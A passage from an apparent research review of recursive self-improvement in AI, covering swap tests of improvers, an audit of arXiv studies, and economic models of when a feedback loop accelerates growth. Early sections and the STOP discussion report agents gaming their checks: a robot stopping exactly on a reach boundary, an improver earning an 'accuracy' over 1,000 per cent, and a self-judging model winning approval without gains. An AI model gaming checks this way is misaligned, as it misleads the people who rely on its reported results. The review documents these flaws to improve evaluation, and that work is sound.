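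The Red Queen Gödel Machine illustrates how much one grader can matter. The panel that scored its proofs included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03, no better than a human-designed baseline at 4.08.

Executable checks can also be flawed. In a robotics experiment by Jiaming Wang, a loop ran for 123 rounds and kept only changes that had passed several trials, yet the robot never completed its target task. The program that checked the robot's reach used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

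### The swap test

Even a perfect audit of a single run can't show that the improver got better, because the system it works on also changes during the run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng demonstrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, early or late, adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. The run pairs the earlier improver with A and the later one with B, so the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the later improver is no better.

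| | Working on A | Working on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (never observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never observed) | 0.8 |

The later improver appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Matching the starting scores doesn't solve the problem, since both systems scored zero. For example, A might lack knowledge the task requires, while B gives correct answers in the wrong format, as the starting agents in the Hyperagents experiments did. The comparison can also underrate a better improver if it works on a system with little room left to improve. More runs won't help if they all pair the improvers and systems in the same way.

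A swap test fills in the missing cells. Researchers save a starting system, give one copy to the earlier improver and one to the later, allow both the same budget, and audit the results. If g(s, I) is the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s, the later improver I′ is better on that system when

g(s, I′) > g(s, I)

In the example, a swap test on A would give 0.1 for both improvers. A result from one starting system applies only to that system, so a broader claim requires averaging results over several starting systems.

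The earlier and later improvers have to start from identical copies of the system they are improving, and the later one can't bring along parts of earlier solutions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected a comparison in a system called SwarmRSI for that reason. The test also has to specify the unit of the budget, because two improvers that make the same number of proposals may use very different amounts of compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed improver measures only whether letting the improver change produces better results over a whole run, so it doesn't qualify either.

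Hyperagents is a borderline case. Two coders separately counted its transfer experiment as a same-start comparison, but the final audit does not, because the task agent moved to the new job together with the meta agent. That objection is fair for the 200-round runs, which began with whole evolved hyperagents, but it doesn't seem to apply to the 50-round test, where each meta agent worked on the original task agent.

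*Who Improves the Robot?* proposes almost the same test for robots. Its definition of a recursive gain requires the old and new improvement procedures to start from the same system and stored experience and to have the same budget. None of the robotics research it surveys meets the full definition.

Repeating the swap test over several generations shows whether each new improver is a bigger advance than the last. If three successive improvers add 10, 12 and 14.4 points to copies of the same system, each beats the one before, and the margin grows from 2 points to 2.4. If they add 10, 12 and 13 points instead, the improvers are still getting better, but the margin shrinks from 2 points to 1.

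### What published studies tested

On 17 October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 report running and evaluating a loop that keeps its changes, and 90 of those describe their own system as recursively self-improving. The table covers these 90.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
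| --- | --- |
| Some test beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks that played no part in any choice | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A baseline with a matched budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more audited runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies claiming that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

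Reruns are probably scarce because each one may involve training models or running thousands of agent sessions. This explains the shortage of swap tests less well, because 23 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver did report a related comparison. The new process did better in 22 of those 23. But seven of them compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine compared something else, such as a changing and a frozen evaluator, and three ran a same-start comparison without reporting that the budgets matched.

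The percentages for held-out tests and reruns are probably too high. An AI assistant first coded every paper. A person then coded a random sample of 30 without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Among the 22 studies in that sample that call their own system recursive, 45 per cent tested on tasks that hadn't been used to make any choice and 14 per cent audited two or more reruns, compared with 60 and 22 per cent in the full count. Nobody checked most of the other codes individually.

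The count of four is more reliable, because an independent coder examined every study that claimed a better improver. With only 26 such studies, though, the 95 per cent interval for the share runs from 6 to 34 per cent. The search also missed unpublished company work and research that uses other names for the same methods. The audit covers only what papers report, so a missing test doesn't mean that a loop failed.

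### The four swap tests

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran the earliest of the four. Their improver is a short program that takes a scoring function, a draft solution and a language model L, asks the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also a piece of code, it can be its own input:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

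An improver's score, û, is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. The model's weights never change. One improved version of the improver kept the three best solutions found so far and alternated between refining them and trying something new.

The researchers ran the loop for four rounds with GPT-4 on one problem, predicting the labels of bit strings from examples that included some wrong labels. They then gave the original improver and one of the better improvers the loop had produced the same starting solutions to five other problems.

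| Problem | Starting solution | Original improver | Evolved improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing grids of strings | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (Maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Labelling bit strings without errors | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence of a better improver, because these problems were not part of the loop. But with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, average performance fell as the improver revised itself, and only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs raised the score by at least 3 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues also found a fault in an early scoring function when an improver returned its predictions in an unexpected shape and got an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent.

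*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that can change a model's training data, harness and weights. A scheduling agent decides which to change next, and after each complete campaign a meta agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. Neither agent can alter the evaluator, the sealed test tasks or the rule for releasing a new version, and the meta agent stays fixed. In the swap test, the original and updated improvers worked on copies of the same released system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Because the test compares only two improvers, it can't show whether the gains would keep growing with further updates.

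The other two studies also favour the later improver, but both involve open-ended work that people or models have to judge. Sivia applied its initial and learned methods of updating skills to the same skill and findings, and the learned method did better. In MASS, the model was better at designing workflows after one generation of training. However, one of the two outside judges was the model that wrote the tasks, and MASS's scores on executable tests did not rise.

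Swap tests don't always favour the newer improver. In one test, an agent discovered by the AIDE² loop and an agent designed by people each had three runs from the same starting point. Their final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and AIDE²'s developers called the result inconclusive.

### How far the evidence goes for each loop

PostTrainBench and Anthropic's test of how well models speed up training code are close to swap tests of successive Claude models, because every model gets the same starting point. Later models do clearly better on both, but the tests can't show how much of that improvement came from Claude's work on its successors and how much came from people's ideas and extra compute.

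The table shows the strongest claim that the evidence supports for each loop, using the order of the five claims listed earlier. No loop has evidence for growing improver gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng classified the evidence for STaR, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, AlphaEvolve, A-Evolve-Training, STOP and MetaRSI. The other rows, and the more favourable reading of Hyperagents, come from applying their criteria to the published results.

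| Loop | Strongest claim supported | Basis and main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Refine | None about the system, which never changes | Better answers on some tasks, with nothing carried over to the next question |
| AlphaZero | Repeatable gains | Success in three games, and similar learning curves in Jones's roughly 200 Hex runs; self-play can leave blind spots |
| STaR | A better final system | Higher test scores, but the test was only partly separate from development |
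| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Gains round after round | Rising AIME scores in one long run; in Yue's smaller run, scores on new problems rose at every checkpoint |
| OPT-125m trained on its own text | None | Later generations got worse |
| Zhou's self-judging model | None | The judge's approval rose while accuracy stayed flat |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A better final system | Higher scores on tasks mostly unused in the search; no swap test |
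| Hyperagents | A better improver, on one task | The 50-round grading test, whose status as a swap test is in dispute |
| SEAL | Gains round after round | Two rounds of better self-edits for most instructions, but the model learning from them changed too |
| DiscoRL | A better final system, in this case a learning rule | Good results on unseen games; the method that adjusts the rule stayed fixed |
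| AlphaEvolve | A better final system | A faster kernel in use at Google, by Google's own figures |
| autoresearch | A better final system, if reruns confirm it | The loop selects changes by the same score it reports |
| A-Evolve-Training | Gains round after round | Four rising leaderboard scores in one campaign that also used the leaderboard for planning |
| STOP | A better improver | Five new problems with GPT-4; the loop failed with weaker models |
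| MetaRSI | A better improver | 7.2 points against 4.9 from the same start |
| Anthropic's use of Claude | A better improver, for small training jobs | Later models do better from the same start; Claude's own contribution is unknown |

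## When a feedback loop speeds up growth: the condition and the estimates

Without repeated swap tests to show whether gains are growing, economists work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for progress to keep speeding up, then look for data on how strong it is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers, the training compute and all other outside inputs did not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

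### The model and its condition

The basic model has four steps.

1. Researchers find better algorithms, which raises algorithmic efficiency, A. This is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, A has tripled.
2. Higher efficiency raises capability, C, because the same chips now train a better model.
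3. A more capable model helps researchers find further improvements, which raises Ȧ, the amount that A gains in a year.
4. The level of A also affects Ȧ directly. Developers have already used the easiest ideas, so the next percentage gain is harder to find.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Let p be the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and q the elasticity of Ȧ to capability. Let d be the direct elasticity of Ȧ to A, with the same researchers and the same models. Progress accelerates by itself when

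d + p × q > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent and Ȧ rises by less than that, the growth rate falls. In industries from farming to semiconductors, d has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research effort. AI adds the product p × q.

Here are two cases with the same d, supposing that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

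| | Fading | Accelerating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| p × q | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Growth rate after each doubling | 13% lower | 15% higher |
| Months for the next three doublings | 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

The fading loop still compounds in absolute terms, but too weakly to sustain the percentage growth rate. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds about 93 months, no matter how many doublings occur. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this result, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. No real system could follow the formula that far, because the elasticities would change first.

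The condition can also be written as p × q/(1 − d) > 1, which compares the strength of the loop with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The left side is 0.71 in the fading case and 1.29 in the accelerating one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related ratio that counts only the part of AI's help that survives the development process, so an agent's idea that nobody has time to review adds nothing.

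Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement feeds into a new model. With a ratio of 1.29 and a new model every six months, a small extra gain can grow by at most 29 per cent every six months, however much research the company does in between. Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 alone, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has a ratio of 1.1. The industry could then accelerate even though neither company could alone.

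### What each kind of loop adds

Revising an answer does not by itself change A or C. It can affect growth only if the answer is useful for AI research, such as when a model corrects a piece of training code and its developers adopt the correction.

Self-training raises C, but q depends on which abilities improve. It was zero for AlphaZero, because a chess program can't help find a better training algorithm. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved at mathematics and programming, which are much closer to AI research, so this kind of training could speed up the search for better algorithms.

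Changes to the training process raise A directly. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which raised A by about 1 per cent. If p × q were 0.5, the resulting better models would speed up further discoveries by about 0.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues similarly say that improvement through automated AI research compounds across systems rather than within one.

### The calibration: 15 per cent needed, 9 per cent estimated

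To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combine human researchers, AI agents and the compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then has three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both estimated to roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. The last factor is about 6.5, assuming that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. The index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of compute, or 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase.

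The middle factor must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, studies had not established any gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity. The engineers' productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to meet the threshold.

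### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The fourfold gain is probably too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling comes to only 4 per cent per point. Researchers are also just one input to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research effort, making researchers four times as productive raises that effort by 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

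But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the last eight points produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

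| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, though nobody outside the companies knows how much weight to give this kind of compute.

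A second way to estimate the gain per point starts from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute at the margin. Multiplying that share by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the current one gives the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on data from 2023. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and they don't publish the actual share.

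In a METR note, two of the economists describe their calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their figures are weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, and do little to settle whether it still is.

### Bottlenecks

A loop can start above the threshold and drop below it when an input other than AI labour runs short. How soon this happens depends on how easily more AI labour can make up for the shortage.

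Economists have studied compute for experiments more than any other input. They use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If it is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research effort. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5, the two inputs have equal weight and compute is fixed, then ten times as much labour raises research effort by 82 per cent and a hundred times as much raises it by 98 per cent. No amount of labour can more than double it.

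*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate is 2.58, so AI labour could largely make up for scarce compute.

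But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, and those models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. Acceleration would then require d to exceed 1 by itself, and human researchers could have produced it without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

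The data don't show which of these estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although it is meant to measure the effect of those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, which is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two sources may define experiments differently.

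Returns from adding more agents may also diminish quickly. METR tested this by having agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements more cheaply than people could, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point at which they stalled is not reliable.

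Data could also limit the loop, since some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, but AI systems could help produce more of the tasks and environments used later in training. Human judgement may be harder to supply than data. If people still have to choose the research directions, each extra agent adds less as agents increasingly outnumber the people who can direct them.

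Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones, as the first two rows of the table above show. This matters because the calibration treats capability as a function of A × T, where T is training compute, so a better algorithm can fully replace more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

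C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

Developers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI agents could look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach's finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that progress would continue at its past rate on fixed compute, but a weaker reason to think it would stop.

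### Acceleration that is temporary or narrow

AI may speed up only some of the work that goes into training. Suppose a model needs two processes, and their compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes have an efficiency of 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process (A₂) ten times as efficient raises A to 0.91, and making it infinitely efficient raises A only to 1. Growth might look explosive while A₂ improves, but the total gain can't exceed a factor of two unless A₁ also improves. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve could save only a limited amount by speeding up one kernel.

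There can also be a limit to how much a process can improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. For this reason, they consider temporary growth spurts very likely. Burtsev's model also has spurts, because improvements get harder to find as a research approach nears its limits. A new approach could start another spurt.

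Acceleration could also be confined to narrow abilities. The loop requires models to get better at finding algorithms, but not at running a business or treating patients. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency keeps improving a model's work on training code but improves its broader abilities less and less, growth in algorithmic efficiency would accelerate. Progress in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results, might accelerate too, while progress in messier work could stay slow.

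The separation might not last, because a system that is good only at optimisation could find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with those messier tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

### Higher and lower estimates

Many earlier estimates assume that AI has already taken over all AI research. Under that assumption, growth speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research produces more than one doubling of software efficiency, because the larger AI workforce that results can produce the next doubling sooner. The table is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) and includes estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

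| Estimate | Evidence | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | How fast efficiency and research inputs grew in several fields | No single figure | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
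| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the whole range is clearly above 1 only for language models. The estimates also treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

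Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research output to only about six times what people produce alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another. If capability improves without efficiency, the same chips are spread across more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

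Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Assuming that longer tasks are harder, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work left to people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, far above the required 1, while the efficiency return of 1.07 is barely above it.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only the return on efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges chosen. The figure also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty most.

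Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent is an estimate of how much recent models have added to research, while Tadepalli estimated where current trends would lead if AI kept taking over research tasks. The two estimates are compatible because a loop that is too weak to speed up growth today can still become strong enough later.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the feedback loop to the whole economy. AI research raises the productivity of research in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough. The six years start when software research is fully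 automated, which no company has achieved.

Economic feedback also takes longer, because a company has to earn or raise money and then build data centres. Politics can interrupt this process. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Nathan Lambert expects much weaker feedback. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training comes from the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

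Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher can benefit from running three or four at once, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects models that hand out tasks to hit the same limit, partly because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. Agents in PostTrainBench rarely changed strategy, which supports his view.

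Lambert's forecast of linear progress is harder to test because it depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index, so a steady rise of 15 points a year is linear on the index but exponential on their measure. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is evidence against linear progress so far, even on the index, but not against his view that progress will level off.

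Cunningham's calibration also provides a check on Naam's estimate that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Comparing 9 per cent with 15 suggests a gap of less than twofold. But if labour is only a third of research effort, the gap is about fivefold with Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain and about elevenfold with a twofold gain. Naam's figure is therefore plausible for recent years, but it may be too high if the newest models add more per point than earlier ones did.

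### A large speed-up without lasting acceleration

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, then AI takes over all AI research and efficiency immediately starts growing ten times as fast. If d + p × q is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency then lowers the growth rate by 19 per cent, and growth would return to its old rate after 2.7 years. By then developers would have made as much progress as in seven years at the old pace. More than four years' worth would come in the first year, when the change would be hard to tell from an explosion.

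This example holds compute fixed. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, a tool from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers the case in which training and inference compute keep growing at a constant exponential rate. Each improvement in software then makes the AI researchers more productive, which leads to a smaller improvement, and so on. With a feedback strength of 0.7, these add up to

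1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … = 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

If compute for AI researchers grows as fast as the human workforce used to, software progress speeds up to about 3.3 times its old rate and then stays there. If software and hardware had each contributed half of all AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast as before.

The multiplier rises steeply with the strength of the feedback, from 2 at a strength of 0.5 to 10 at 0.9, and it grows without bound as the strength approaches 1. It also depends on compute continuing to grow. If compute growth halved when AI took over the research, software would speed up by about 1.7 times instead of 3.3.

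The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop on either side of the threshold. Burtsev adds that a loop only slightly above the threshold may amplify improvements so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. To tell which side its loop is on, a company would have to estimate, for several generations of models, how much each one raised research productivity and how much harder the next improvement was to find.
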